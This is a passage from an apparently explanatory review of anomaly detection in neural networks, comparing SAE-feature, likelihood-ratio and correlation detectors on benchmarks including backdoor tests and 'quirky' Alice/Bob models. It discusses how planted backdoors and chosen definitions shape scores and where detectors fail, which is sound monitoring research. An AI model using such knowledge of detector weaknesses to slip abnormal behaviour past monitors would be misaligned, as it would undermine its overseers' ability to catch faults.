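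*p*(*j* | *i*) = (*C*(*i*, *j*) + α) / (*N*(*i*) + α*D*)

where *C*(*i*, *j*) is the number of reference texts with this pair, *N*(*i*) is the sum of these counts over all *j*, *D* is the number of features (about 16,000), and α is a constant that keeps unseen pairs from having zero probability. The anomaly score is the average of −log *p* over all pairs in the text. This is the low-probability definition again, with pairs of features as the groups.

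They compared it with a likelihood ratio between the original model and a copy trained further on the permitted subject. The original model serves as the alternative, roughly "text in general". These are results for Gemma 2 2B, with false alarm rates at the threshold that catches 95% of the anomalous texts:

| Normal texts | Anomalous texts | Feature pairs: AUROC | Feature pairs: false alarms | Likelihood ratio: AUROC | Likelihood ratio: false alarms |
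|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Film reviews | 92% | 62% | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| One news topic | Three other topics | 88–98% | 3–51% | 73–82% | 67–80% |
| Requests of 150 known kinds | Other requests | 74% | 83% | 87% | 56% |

Feature pairs did better on news topics, but much worse on film reviews. The worst result was on CLINC150, a collection of short requests to an assistant on topics such as banking. Shaheen and Mendelson explain that the 150 kinds of request are more specific than the features, so different requests activate many of the same features. With the larger model Gemma 2 9B, the false alarm rate on CLINC150 dropped to 48%, but the AUROC on news topics was lower in every case.

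### When almost everything is in the training data

Shaheen and Mendelson use the permitted subject as the reference distribution because the training data would make a poor one. When a language model is trained on a large part of the web, its training data includes film reviews, banking requests and news on every topic. Hardly any ordinary text is clearly outside that distribution, so a detector that used it as the reference would flag almost nothing.

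To get a clear boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a small version of GPT-2 only on simple children's stories without typos, so that every typo would be new to the model. They then added typos to a growing share of the words and counted the active SAE features. The count rose almost linearly, and was nearly 30% higher when every word had a typo than when none did.

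They combined this effect with the SAE's reconstruction error in one score:

*F* = (reconstruction error)/*s* + sum over features of *z*_i log((1 − *p*_i)/*p*_i)

Here *s* is the median error on the SAE's training data, *z*_i is the strength of feature *i*, and *p*_i is the share of training examples on which that feature is active. The score is high if the SAE reconstructs the activations badly or uses rarely active features, which raise the score more than common ones do.

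Typos in the input to a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, are harder to classify. The model answered 66.7% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects. With typos in 5% of the words, its accuracy fell to 51.0%, and more features were active. The typos clearly matter, but a net drop of about 16 points suggests that they didn't change whether most answers were correct. Typos are also common in real messages, so whether an alarm is correct again depends on whether the engineer wants to detect unfamiliar text or wrong answers.

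### The benchmark supplies the definition

The design of each of these experiments fixes what counts as an anomaly. In the backdoor tests, it is any input with the trigger. In the quirky models, it is a name from Bob's list, and in the story experiment, it is a typo. This makes it possible to score a detector, but a high score shows only that the detector's results match the chosen definition.

The news experiment shows how arbitrary the choice can be. With business news as the reference data, articles labelled "science and technology" counted as anomalies. Shaheen and Mendelson examined the anomalies that their detector passed with the most confidence. Many were about earnings and markets, including one on higher profits at Intel. Conversely, articles labelled "business" that described new software or a faster wireless network looked like technology news. The benchmark counts all these as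 errors, although a reader might well agree with the detector.

Benchmarks can also disagree about whether an alarm on the same kind of input is correct. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) compares an image's SAE features with the average features of its predicted class. It counts ImageNet photographs with added noise or blur as anomalies, along with images from new classes. OpenOOD v1.5 counts corrupted photographs of familiar classes as normal.

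Planted anomalies may also be unusually easy to find. A backdoor gives the network one separate mechanism that hundreds of test inputs share, which helps any method that looks for groups among them. A real failure may happen only once or involve a slight change to a normal mechanism. Lyons Keenan and colleagues use backdoors because researchers cannot reliably obtain networks that develop abnormal reasoning naturally, and they hope the methods will also work on such networks. Johnston and colleagues warn that detection could drop to chance on real tasks and recommend benchmarks closer to the intended use.

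### Normal inputs that are themselves new

Most of these benchmarks lack unfamiliar but harmless inputs, a gap Axelsson objected to in an intrusion test. The normal inputs in the backdoor tests come from the same source as the trusted ones, and those in the news experiment are other articles on the same topic.

The quirky-model study is an exception because its normal test prompts had harder questions than the reference data and names that were new to the detector. The strong results on arithmetic are therefore encouraging. They fit Xu's suggestion that a network still adds in the same way when the numbers are larger than before.

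However, the AUROC compares hard Alice-like prompts with hard Bob-like ones, so it can't show whether a threshold set on easy prompts would still work. Suppose the scores of easy Alice prompts average 0, hard Alice prompts 5 and hard Bob prompts 10, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is 99.98%. But a threshold of 2.3, which flags 1% of the easy prompts, also flags 99.6% of the hard Alice prompts, even though they are harmless.

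Two of the tasks accidentally included an even larger harmless change. In the science questions, more than 99% of the easy statements were true and more than 99% of the hard ones were false. The detectors did poorly on this task even though the activations for Alice and Bob were well separated, which usually meant good detection. Johnston and colleagues suggest that the change in labels may have contributed. A detector that measures distance from easy, true statements can score Alice's hard, false ones as anomalous. But detection worked well on Mistral in the population task, which had a similar reversal.

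In a smaller test of this kind, Lyons Keenan and colleagues added noise to all the trusted images but not to the test images. Without noise, a version that averages the correlations within each class and takes the highest average had a higher AUROC than the average correlation. With the strongest noise, the AUROC of the per-class version fell from 99.7% to 71.7%, while that of the average correlation stayed at about 98%.
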